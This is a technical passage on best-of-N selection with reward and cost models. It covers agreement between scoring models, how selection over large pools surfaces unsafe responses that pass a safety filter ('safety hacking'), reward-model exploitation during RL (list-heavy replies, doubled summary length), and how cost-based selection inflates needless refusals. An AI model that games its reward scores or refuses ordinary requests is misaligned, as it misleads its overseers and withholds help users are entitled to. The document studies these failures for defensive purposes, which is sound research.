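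The row for N = 2 also gives the rank correlation τ, because two models pick the same response from a pair exactly when the pair is concordant. For summaries, τ is 2 × 0.781 − 1 = 0.56 with different pretraining and 0.72 with the same pretraining. In the normal model, these values correspond to Pearson correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

As with Landesberg's judges, the correlation between the two models' scores should then equal the fraction of the possible gain that one model's choice achieves on the other's scale. Eisenstein and colleagues' average rewards for summaries give fractions of 0.76 and 0.89 at both N = 16 and N = 64. The normal model fits these data well.

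Scoring models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 as the best only 26 percent of the time, but one model's pick achieved 76 percent of the possible gain in the other model's score.

These correlations can also serve as estimates of reliability. In the classical model of measurement error, two equally reliable models with independent errors have a correlation equal to their reliability. The 0.90 correlation between models with the same pretraining overestimates reliability because those models share errors. The 0.77 correlation between models with different pretraining may also be too high, because all the models learned from the same comparisons. Reliability estimates used to correct ρ for noise should therefore come from scoring models with separate pretraining and, ideally, separate training data.

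Agreement also depends on which language model wrote the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of one reward model and sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training. The average Spearman correlation between reward models fell as training continued, especially when the language model was allowed to change more from its starting point. Training had made the summaries less like those on which the reward models had learned to agree.

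### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

If each reward model makes different mistakes, combining several should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and combined their scores using the mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation. Each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, which can differ between models. The minimum would therefore tend to come from whichever model had the lowest constant, whatever the response. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

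A larger T5 model judged how often the selected response beat one from the same language model without selection. These are the win rates for ensembles that used the mean:

| | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Best of 32 replies | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best, as one would expect if those members shared fewer errors. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could make some of the same mistakes. A version of PaLM 2 that was not trained on those comparisons also preferred the ensembles' choices to a single model's on both tasks, though for replies the difference between the two types of ensemble was not significant.

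Ensembles did not correct mistakes that all their members made. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble's scores for reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human comparisons, where annotators had shown no preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length. Training can push responses much further than best-of-N selection does, but these results show that agreement between scoring models is weak evidence that their scores are right.

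### Reward models from different developers

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their random seeds, so their disagreements reflect both error and different standards for a good response. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness subsets of HH-RLHF. Ichihara and colleagues compared five reward models with a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, which they used as the reference because it agrees well with human preferences.

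The first number in each table cell is the average Spearman correlation with Eurus. The second is how often Eurus scored the model's best-of-128 choice above a random response.

| Reward model | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62, 97.0% | 0.75, 99.2% | 0.60, 92.9% |
| OASST | 0.39, 79.5% | 0.39, 76.4% | 0.37, 73.3% |
| PairRM | 0.33, 72.9% | 0.34, 76.7% | 0.36, 72.0% |
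| SHP-XL | 0.35, 70.6% | 0.50, 84.9% | 0.14, 53.7% |
| SHP-Large | 0.29, 69.7% | 0.38, 76.3% | 0.09, 47.3% |

Models with higher correlations generally made better choices. Most of the correlations are well below the 0.77 found between T5 models with different pretraining, though that figure is a Pearson correlation for another task. Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap.

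The two SHP models agreed with Eurus moderately well on helpfulness prompts but hardly at all on harmlessness prompts. They may give good refusals low scores where Eurus gives high ones, in which case the disagreement would reflect a difference in what the models measure and not just noise. Ichihara and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the Eurus scores could also be the inaccurate ones.

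SHP-Large's result on harmlessness prompts is also worse than its correlation predicts. For a Spearman correlation of 0.09, the normal model predicts that the best-of-128 choice will beat a random response about 57 percent of the time, but it did so 47.3 percent of the time, no better than a random pick. Even a method that used no reward model and returned the response most similar to the rest of the pool beat SHP-Large's choice 57.4 percent of the time. The weak positive correlation over the whole pool evidently did not carry over to the responses SHP-Large scored highest.

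### The missing measurement for reward and cost

A short search of the literature found no direct measurement of ρ between a reward model and a cost model, or of how often the highest-reward response is also the lowest-cost one. The search covered recent pairs of models and the Beaver reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues' project.

Scores for calculating ρ should not be hard to find, because researchers still use the Beaver models to score responses for both goals. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses them to evaluate trained language models and reverses the sign of the cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses an early version for both training and evaluation, and warns that it may score some responses inaccurately because of its training data. Researchers who score several responses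 per prompt in this way could calculate ρ from the scores they already have.

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often scoring models pick different responses. Its training method samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them with one model for usefulness and another for harmlessness. A response counts as conflicting if it is above the group's average on one score and below it on the other. The method discards the most conflicted responses, or all conflicting ones in its stricter version. On general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, conflicting responses kept appearing throughout training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lasting tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

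Persistent conflict does not establish a tension, however, because unrelated scores also produce conflicting responses. In the normal model, the expected share is

conflict ratio = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

or 40 percent for ρ = −0.3, 50 percent for ρ = 0 and 60 percent for ρ = 0.3. A ratio that stayed at 40 percent throughout training would mean that helpfulness and harmlessness mostly went together. In fact, Liu and colleagues report that the average usefulness and harmlessness scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tended to rise together during training.

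Training code can also calculate the correlation itself. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) computes the Pearson correlation between every pair of rewards in each pool and uses it to set the size of each training update. Its experiments cover programming, tool use and the security of AI agents, not helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same calculation would work for reward and cost. If a reward is constant within a pool, the method sets its correlations to zero, which suits the training formula but would pull an average of ρ towards zero.

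Errors in the cost model could inflate disagreement even when every response is safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, objects that Dai and colleagues' model must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. It also argues that comparisons outweigh the safety labels, because k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. The first objection holds, but the second is weaker because Dai and colleagues' loss includes two label terms for every comparison. In a pool of safe responses, the one with the lowest cost may therefore be ranked first because of a difference that has little to do with harm.

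### What the existing studies can stand in for

The T5 results give a rough ceiling for agreement between reward and cost. If helpfulness and harmlessness were the same quality, and the reward and cost models were as noisy as two T5 models with different pretraining, the response with the highest reward would also have the lowest cost in only 40 to 44 percent of pools of 16. If the scores were unrelated, this would happen in 6 percent of pools. An agreement rate of 13 percent should therefore be compared with a ceiling of about 40 percent instead of 100. The ceiling would be higher if the reward and cost models were more reliable or shared errors.

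Researchers could measure the ceiling directly by scoring each pool with two reward models and two cost models. If the two reward models correlate at 0.77, and so do the two cost models, and reward and cost correlate at −0.25, the correlation corrected for noise is −0.25/0.77, or −0.32. The studies of reward models indicate how much noise to expect, but not the sign or size of the correlation between helpfulness and harm. Human labels that conflict on the two goals give some evidence about the sign, but they mostly cover selected pairs of responses.

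### What a study should report

A study of reward and cost scores should publish at least seven things:

- The pool size. The same T5 models agreed on 62 percent of pools of 4 and 26 percent of pools of 64.
- The model that wrote the responses, with its system prompt and sampling temperature. Training can change how well scoring models agree, and the share of refusals affects ρ.
- The types of prompt, with separate results for each. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that rankings of the models were similar across most helpfulness tasks but varied widely between harm topics. Results for privacy may therefore say little about results for specialised advice.
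- The distribution of ρ across prompts, and the number of pools in which it is undefined.
- The rate at which the reward-best and lowest-cost responses coincide, next to the 1/N expected by chance. With 500 pools of 16, the standard error around the chance rate of 6.3 percent is about 1.1 points, so a rate of 13 percent would be clearly above chance.
- The share of reward-best responses that are unsafe, next to the share for all responses. People or a separate judge should check a sample for what Wachi and colleagues call safety hacking, the selection of an unsafe response that the safety model has passed.
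- The average reward lost by returning the lowest-cost response instead of the reward-best one.

In the normal model, the reward lost is (1 + ρ) × m(N) standard deviations. For a pool of 16, the loss is 1.24 standard deviations at ρ = −0.3, 1.77 at ρ = 0 and 2.83 at ρ = 0.6. If rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the loss at ρ = 0 is 1.41 points, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a judge would prefer the highest-reward response about 80 percent of the time.

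## Why the top of the ranking can matter more than the correlation

According to a third view, the costs of the highest-reward responses matter more than the correlation between reward and cost over the whole pool. Best-of-N returns only one response, so the costs of the others don't affect the user. The correlation depends on every response, and it can stay almost the same while the returned response changes from unsafe to safe.

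In the pool of eight responses used to explain rank correlation, A had the highest reward and an unsafe cost of 2.4, and B had the second-highest reward and a safe cost of −0.6. Swapping those two costs makes the reward-best response safe but lowers the correlation only a little. The sum of the squared rank differences rises from 44 to 50, so Spearman's ρ falls from 0.48 to 0.40. The number of concordant pairs drops from 19 to 18, so Kendall's τ falls from 0.36 to 0.29.

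Larger pools make the correlation even less sensitive to such a swap. If the two responses with the highest rewards have the highest and lowest costs in the pool, swapping their costs changes Spearman's ρ by 12/(N(N + 1)), which is 0.003 for a pool of 64. If the same swap happened in each of 500 such pools, the mean ρ would change by about half its standard error.

### How selection weights the pool

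Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a standard formula that gives the weight of each part of the ranking. Let w be the share of a language model's responses to a prompt that have a lower reward than a given response, and let h(w) be the chance that a response at that level is unsafe. A response at level w beats N − 1 others with probability w^(N−1), and any of the N responses could be the winner. Therefore

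chance that the reward-best response is unsafe = ∫ h(w) N w^(N−1) dw, with w running from 0 to 1.

The weight N w^(N−1) shifts towards the top of the reward ranking as N grows. The chance that the highest-reward response of N comes from the top 1 percent of the model's responses is 4 percent for N = 4, 15 percent for N = 16, 47 percent for N = 64 and 92 percent for N = 256.

Suppose the 1 percent of responses with the highest reward change from the least harmful the model can write to the most harmful. Spearman's ρ rises by only 0.06. If those responses were all safe before and are all unsafe now, the risk from best-of-64 rises by 47 percentage points, while the risk from best-of-4 rises by 4. The argument against relying on correlation is therefore much stronger for large pools than for small ones.

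### Unsafe responses that pass a filter

Wachi and colleagues apply this argument to systems that filter responses for safety before ranking them by reward. Their filter is a learned model that scores each response's safety from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and passes responses that score at least b. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passed the filter but is unsafe.

How often this happens depends on two quantities, the upper reward tails of the safe and unsafe responses that pass. For any reward threshold t,

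- s(t) is the probability that a single sampled response passes the filter, is safe and has a reward above t;
- u(t) is the probability that a single sampled response passes the filter, is unsafe and has a reward above t.

Each tail depends both on how often the language model writes such responses and on how highly the reward model scores them. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for every t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

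(1 − s(t))^N − (1 − s(t) − u(t))^N.

This is the probability that no safe response that passes has a reward above t while at least one unsafe response does. In that case an unsafe response must win. By the same reasoning, a safe response must win if at least one safe response has a reward above t and no unsafe one does, so the probability of safety hacking is at most

1 − (1 − u(t))^N + (1 − s(t) − u(t))^N.

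If s(t) is 0.001, u(t) is 0.01 and N is 200, the probability of safety hacking is between 71 and 98 percent. A different t may tighten either bound.

The lower bound is simplest when some unsafe responses score above every safe one. If these responses make up 1 percent of samples, s(t) is zero at the highest safe score and the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 500. A single unfiltered sample would be one of these responses 1 percent of the time.

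Scores that are accurate on average can still lead a system to return an unsafe response. Suppose a language model has only two possible responses to a prompt, a safe one and an unsafe one that turns up once in 1,000 samples. The safety model wrongly passes the unsafe response, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. Because the unsafe response is rare, the root-mean-square error of the safety scores is only about 0.03. Yet a system that draws 3,000 samples returns the unsafe response 95 percent of the time.

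### When unsafe selection becomes certain

Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if there are thresholds t, one for each N, such that

N × s(t) → 0 and N × u(t) → ∞.

N × s(t) is the expected number of safe responses above the threshold, and N × u(t) is the expected number of unsafe ones. The condition therefore holds if the threshold can rise with N so that the first number falls toward zero while the second keeps growing. This can happen when a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, with a wider spread on the unsafe responses that pass than on the safe ones. Even if the unsafe responses are rarer and worse on average, the wider spread eventually gives one of them the highest score as N grows, as long as true quality varies within a limited range.

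Wachi and colleagues simulated such a case with a toy problem in which 39 percent of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60 percent. The safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3 percent with one sample to 99.96 percent with 8,192 samples. The average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20, even though the system was choosing by the reward model's scores.

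The correlation in this toy problem does not reveal the risk at the top of the ranking. Among the responses that pass, an unsafe response has a higher reward score than a safe one only 28 percent of the time. With the unsafe label as the cost, Spearman's ρ is about −0.12. In the normal model, a negative ρ means that more samples make the returned response safer.

When Wachi and colleagues gave the unsafe responses the same error spread as the safe ones, safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead, it reached 69.7 percent at N = 8,192. When no unsafe response could pass the filter, safety hacking never happened. A large N is therefore harmful only when the filter passes some unsafe responses and some of those have high reward scores.

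Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same mechanism for mathematics and programming, where the choice is between correct and incorrect answers. If both groups have normally distributed rewards, the highest reward in each is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln N). The means matter more when N is small, and the standard deviations matter more when it is large. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the wider spread, the incorrect ones catch up at about

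N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000, so a small difference in spread may never matter in practice. The formula also ignores how common each group is. It gives a crossover at 1.3 samples for the toy problem, but because only one in 40 of the responses that pass is unsafe, a direct calculation shows that it takes between 500 and 600 samples for half of the selections to be unsafe.

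Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but incorrect ones often had more variable rewards. This combination makes best-of-N improve at first and then get worse as N grows. Unsafe responses may not follow the same pattern, since correctness is different from safety.

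### The Beaver and Skywork experiment

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models. They sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts, taken from three collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter, with b set at 0.95, and Beaver, from Dai and colleagues' project, as the reward model. They used another classifier, the one published with HarmBench, to decide which responses were actually unsafe.

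They then replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels. All the percentages in the table are shares of the cases in which the system returned a response.

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe selections at N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe selections at N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response passed, N = 256 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored every safe one, N = 256 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

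The last two rows split the unsafe selections by cause. If only unsafe responses pass the filter, every reward model must select an unsafe one. If both safe and unsafe responses pass, the selection is unsafe when an unsafe response has the highest reward. At N = 1 there is only one response, so all 9.1 percent belong to the case without a safe alternative.

This split shows that the increase comes from the ranking. Larger pools contain more safe responses as well as more unsafe ones, and the share of cases without a safe alternative fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. Cases in which an unsafe response outscored every safe one more than offset this fall with Beaver but not with Skywork. The filter cannot explain this difference between the reward models, because it passed the same responses for both.

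The reward distributions fit this explanation. With Beaver, unsafe responses that passed the filter were more likely than safe ones to have very high rewards, and with Skywork the reverse was true. Selecting with Beaver raised Beaver's own scores but lowered a separate quality score from GPT-5-mini, which penalised both unsafe and unhelpful responses.

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver test with a different filter, ShieldGemma, set to pass about the same share of responses. Unsafe selections rose from 12.1 to 14.8 percent, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. That increase alone would not be convincing, but the unsafe selections split in a similar way to those in the Beaver test. Cases without a safe alternative fell from 12.1 to 1.0 percent, while cases in which an unsafe response outscored every safe one rose from zero to 13.8 percent. When both safe and unsafe responses passed,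 an unsafe one won 35 percent of the time. These figures imply that both passed on about 39 percent of prompts, so the ranking could not affect safety on the rest.

Beaver and Skywork differ in purpose as well as in their tails. Beaver was trained on helpfulness rankings that ignored harm. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of general preference models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, that also do well on safety benchmarks. Skywork's scores probably include some penalty for harm. If so, its ρ with a cost model would be lower than Beaver's over the whole pool, and a correlation might have predicted which of the two was safer. Wachi and colleagues did not report one, so their experiment shows that the ranking matters, but not that the top of the ranking revealed a danger the correlation would have missed.

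The closest published evidence on that question concerns an earlier reward model from the same project as Beaver. Ji and colleagues wrote in *BeaverTails* that the model's helpfulness scores were "not significantly correlated" with the safe label on a test set. If the same was true of Beaver, the top of its ranking favored unsafe responses even though the correlation was near zero. But the *BeaverTails* result combined responses to different prompts, so it could have hidden a positive correlation within each prompt.

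### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to stop the system from putting all of its weight on the highest reward. Suppose that a system picked at random among the responses that pass the filter. Its risk would be κ, the unsafe share of those responses. For any other selection rule, let a response's weight be its chance of being returned divided by its chance under the random pick, and let C be the average squared weight under the random pick. Then

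|chance of an unsafe response − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

For the random pick, C is 1 and the risk is exactly κ. For best-of-N with N responses that pass, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound soon becomes too loose to rule anything out as N grows.

Constrained pessimistic sampling keeps C below a fixed limit. It first clips the rewards to a range of width R, so that no extreme score can dominate. It then picks a response at random with weights

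weight = max(0, (reward − c) / β),

where the system chooses c so that the weights average 1, and developers choose β to set the degree of caution. If four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pass the filter, β = 1 gives them chances of 0, 8, 33 and 58 percent. With β = 0.1 the method always returns the best one, as best-of-N would, and with β = 10 the chances are 21, 24, 26 and 29 percent.

C is then at most 1 + R/β, so the risk is at most

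κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

for every N. This guarantee can be very loose. In the toy problem, with R = 4, β = 1 and κ = 0.025, it allows a risk of up to 34 percent, but the simulated risk stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every N. With β = 0.02, which is close to plain selection, it reached 15.2 percent at N = 8,192.

Constrained pessimistic sampling also kept the risk closer to that of a random pick when Wachi and colleagues used Beaver. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8 percent for plain selection. Skywork tended to give its highest rewards to safe responses, so plain selection benefited from choosing the top one, while constrained pessimistic sampling sometimes chose lower-ranked responses, which were more often unsafe. The bound limits how far the risk can move from κ in either direction, so protecting against a bad ranking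 also means losing part of the benefit of a good one. The method also cannot remove unsafe responses that the filter has let through.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about quality. They judge a method by how often its response beats an unselected one. They prove that if the reward model orders most pairs of responses correctly, plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and an earlier method that limits C in the same way can do much worse than their own alternative. They agree that best-of-N remains vulnerable when N is too large. A cap on N may therefore be a better safeguard than a more cautious selection rule when the reward model ranks responses well.

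*Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts the degree of caution to how heavy the upper tail of the reward scores is. This needs no safety labels, but the shape of the reward distribution is not enough to tell whether the responses in its tail are safe. In Gui and colleagues' tests on correctness, a simple measure of the spread of the upper scores did worse than chance at predicting where a cap on N would help.

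### How far to trust the experiment

Wachi and colleagues' safety labels came from a HarmBench classifier. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the same classifier with the majority judgement of human annotators on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4 percent of the harmful responses, but 16.5 percent of the responses it flagged were ones that most annotators judged harmless. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the harmless responses. If it did so at the same rate on Qwen's responses, false alarms alone could account for the 9.1 percent of selections labelled unsafe at N = 1.

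The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than the absolute rates because both used the same labels. But it could be biased if the classifier tends to mislabel the detailed, cooperative answers that Beaver ranks highly. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which compares automated safety judges, found only moderate to substantial agreement between them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and another classifier, WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 for the other pairs. But overall trends were mostly consistent across judges. Human labels on a few hundred of the selected responses would show how much of the increase is real.

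The prompts were adversarial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where unsafe responses are much rarer. All the responses came from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and a model that refuses more consistently would produce fewer unsafe responses that could rank first. The largest pool had 256 responses, so the experiment can't confirm that unsafe selection becomes certain as the pool grows. The theory also assumes independent samples and does not cover systems that revise their answers in response to the scores.

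### The case for the correlation

The correlation is cheap to compute and uses every response in the pool, whereas the unsafe rate among reward-best responses uses one response per prompt. It also describes small pools well. In a pair of responses, the one with the higher reward wins, so the order of pairs determines the result of best-of-2 completely. With P concordant, Q discordant and T total pairs, as in Kendall's τ-b, and with safe and unsafe labels as the cost,

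risk for two responses drawn from the pool = unsafe share of the pool + (P − Q) / (2T).

A positive correlation with the unsafe label therefore always means that best-of-2 is riskier than a single sample.

For larger N, the correlation predicts the average change in cost if the tails are regular, as in the normal model. Real scores are sometimes regular enough, as with the five judges Landesberg compared.

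Gui and colleagues' results also favor the correlation more than their theory might suggest. They tested 13 reward models on five types of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four responses with the highest rewards were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on Python programming problems. They then tried to predict where a cap on N would improve the results on held-out data. Their statistic for the top four responses had an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank accuracy, which measures how well the reward model orders responses over the whole pool, had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant.

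The correlation cannot rule out a failure at the top, though. In simulations, Gui and colleagues added errors with different tails to the true reward and varied the correlation between the true and learned rewards. With normally distributed errors, best-of-N kept improving up to the largest pool, which had 512 responses. With much heavier-tailed errors, it eventually got worse at all six correlations they tried, and a higher correlation only delayed the decline. In another simulation, the errors were normal but larger for poor responses, as in the toy problem. One reward model had a rank accuracy of 82.8 percent but still made best-of-N worse.

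For pools of 4 or 8 responses, the correlation usually gives a fair idea of the risk. For pools in the hundreds, a developer needs data on the top responses, especially if the reward model learned to ignore harm.

### A statistic for the top responses

Gui and colleagues' statistic is easy to adapt to safety. Take the k responses in each pool with the highest rewards and calculate

top excess = unsafe share of those k responses − unsafe share of the whole pool,

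then average over prompts. A positive value means that unsafe responses are overrepresented at the top. Like a rank correlation, it depends only on the order of the rewards. Its main cost is that it needs reliable safety labels, although people only have to check the top responses and a random sample of the rest.

The choice of k should depend on how many responses the system will sample, since best-of-N mostly picks from the top 1/N of the ranking. For a system that samples 8 responses, a study with pools of 64 should use k = 8. If k is too large, the statistic can fail to reflect a change at the very top. In the pool of eight responses, swapping the costs of A and B leaves the top excess at zero for k = 2 but changes it from +50 to −50 percentage points for k = 1.

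A study can also use each large pool to calculate the risk for every smaller N. In a pool of K responses, let j be a response's rank by reward, from 1 for the lowest to K for the highest. If the system draws N of the K responses at random, the response with rank j wins with probability

If we draw N different responses at random from a pool of K, the probability that the response ranked j-th from the bottom is the best one drawn is (number of ways to choose N − 1 responses from the j − 1 below it) / (number of ways to choose N from K).

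Adding these probabilities over the unsafe responses gives the risk. Here are the results for the pool of eight:

| Responses drawn | Risk with the original costs | Risk after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 54% |
| 4 | 66% | 44% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The swap hardly affects a system that draws two responses, for which the correlation is a good guide, but it reverses the outcome for a system that draws all eight. Averaged over several hundred prompts, such a curve would show the N at which the risk starts to rise. Gui and colleagues recommend choosing a cap on N from half of the data and checking it on the other half. In their six problem cases, this raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. They also warn against extending the curve beyond the size of the pool, because a pool of 32 can easily contain none of the rare responses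 that would win in a pool of 1,000.

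## Choosing a response with both scores

In the pool of eight responses used to explain rank correlation, selecting by reward alone returns A (reward 3.1, cost 2.4), which is unsafe. B (reward 2.6, cost −0.6) is safe, and a judge would prefer A to B for helpfulness only 62 percent of the time. Most developers would gladly use B instead, but that requires a selection rule that includes cost.

Selecting by cost alone returns H, the refusal, which has the lowest reward in the pool. Refusals contain little that could be harmful, so they tend to have the lowest cost even when the question is harmless. If a model refuses a harmless question 10 percent of the time, a pool of 16 responses contains at least one refusal 81 percent of the time. If refusals always have the lowest cost, selecting by cost raises the refusal rate to 81 percent.

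Training for low cost has a similar effect. Liang and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that rarely call for a refusal. The model refused 21.2 percent of them after Safe RLHF and 18.9 percent after Reward Soup, but only 6.5 percent after BFPO, a variant of DPO. They also tested two versions of their own Preference Vector. The version built with DPO refused 10.1 percent. The version built with reinforcement learning against learned scoring models refused 69.8 percent, although its average harmlessness score was much better (5.93 against 3.25).

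The second version also scored higher on helpfulness (2.47 versus 2.00), even though a third of the helpfulness prompts came from TruthfulQA. Good averages on both scores therefore don't rule out needless refusals, so developers should count refusals separately.

### Five rules applied to one pool

| Rule | Response chosen from the pool of eight |
|---|---|
| Highest reward | A |
| Lowest cost | H |
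| Highest reward among responses with a cost of zero or below | B |
| Highest value of reward − λ × cost | A for λ below 0.17, B up to 0.79, D up to 1.7, H above that |
| Highest value of reward rank − cost rank | B and D tie |

The first breakpoint for λ is where A and B have equal scores, 3.1 − 2.4λ = 2.6 + 0.6λ. In this pool, each of the four undominated responses scores highest at some value of λ, though that isn't true of every pool.

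The filter in the third row depends only on the order of the rewards and the sign of each cost. The weighted score in the fourth row depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Its weight, λ, is the number of reward points worth giving up to lower the cost by one point, so doubling every reward score would double all three breakpoints. Using one λ for all prompts assumes that a point of reward and a point of cost each have the same value on every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap measures how often judges would agree on the order, whatever the prompt, but not how much the difference matters. For example, a one-point gap in cost can separate two nearly harmless recipes or two sets of instructions for a weapon.

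The weighted score also contains no safety boundary. Adding 1 to every cost changes the filter's choice from B to D but lowers every weighted score by the same amount, λ, so the weighted choice stays the same. The boundary affects the weighted choice only if developers use it when setting λ.

Ranks avoid the problem of scale but discard where the boundary is and how far each response is from it. If the label terms in the cost model's training worked as intended, σ(cost) estimates the chance that annotators would label a response unsafe. The estimate is 35 percent for B, 12 percent for D and 2 percent for H. In a pool where every cost is below −5, it is under 1 percent for all responses, yet the highest and lowest cost ranks are as far apart as in a dangerous pool.

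A filter at zero works only if zero accurately separates safe responses from unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses and found that it gave unsafe scores to 422 of the 466 safe ones, so a filter with that error rate would discard about nine in ten safe responses. The model gave the correct sign for 57.8 percent of all responses in this test, compared with the 85.8 percent that Dai and colleagues had reported, but the test was run by the developers of a rival model. Anyone using a published cost model should check its zero point on responses from their own system.

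### Setting λ from a limit on average cost

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, replaces a guess at λ with a limit on average cost. It starts from the constrained problem behind Safe RLHF:

maximise average reward − β × divergence, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution of responses differs from the language model's own. β sets the penalty for this difference, and τ is the limit on cost.

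For any fixed λ, subtracting λ × cost from the reward turns this into a problem without a constraint, and that problem has an exact solution. It multiplies the original probability of each response by

exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This distribution is the tilted policy. Substituting it back into the problem leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual:

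g(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln[average over responses of exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)] + λτ.

The λ that minimises g solves the original problem, so we can search for one number instead of searching over every possible way of answering.

The search is easy because of the slope of g, which is τ minus the average cost of the tilted policy. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average cost equals the limit. (If the average cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is necessary.) As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of

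average variance of cost within prompts / β.

Raising λ never increases the average cost, because a variance can't be negative. It moves probability from more harmful responses to less harmful ones, which lowers the average as long as the costs differ. A binary search can therefore find the λ that brings the average cost to the limit. It repeatedly halves the range of possible values and keeps the half that contains the right one.

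Suppose a language model can write only the eight responses in the pool, each with equal probability, and β is 1. The tilted policy then has these properties:

| λ | Average reward | Average cost | Chance of an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 0.97 | 64% |
| 0.35 | 2.21 | 0.00 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | −0.40 | 28% |
| 1 | 1.48 | −1.46 | 7% |

With a limit of zero, the search stops at about λ = 0.35. The average cost is then exactly zero, but 38 percent of the responses are still unsafe.

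### LARA in practice

Chittepu and colleagues estimated λ from 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 sampled responses each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of these prompts, which took about two minutes, and chose the 97.5th percentile of the results so that any error would probably be on the cautious side. They then used this λ to select responses from fresh pools of 20.

For Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues set a limit of −4, and λ came out at about 0.6. For Qwen2.5-3B, whose responses were more harmful to begin with, they set a limit of 0.8, and λ was 2.0. Under the usual convention, a limit of 0.8 allows the average response to be unsafe. That convention may not apply here, because they describe training their cost model with the standard comparison loss, which doesn't fix a zero point.

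They also varied the limit for Llama:

| Limit on average cost (τ) | λ | Average cost of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The selected responses met every cost limit that had a solution. Between limits of −4.25 and −4.50, λ grew tenfold, so each further reduction in cost score required giving up much more reward. Beyond that point, the pools didn't contain enough responses with low cost scores, and only a different language model could have met the limit.

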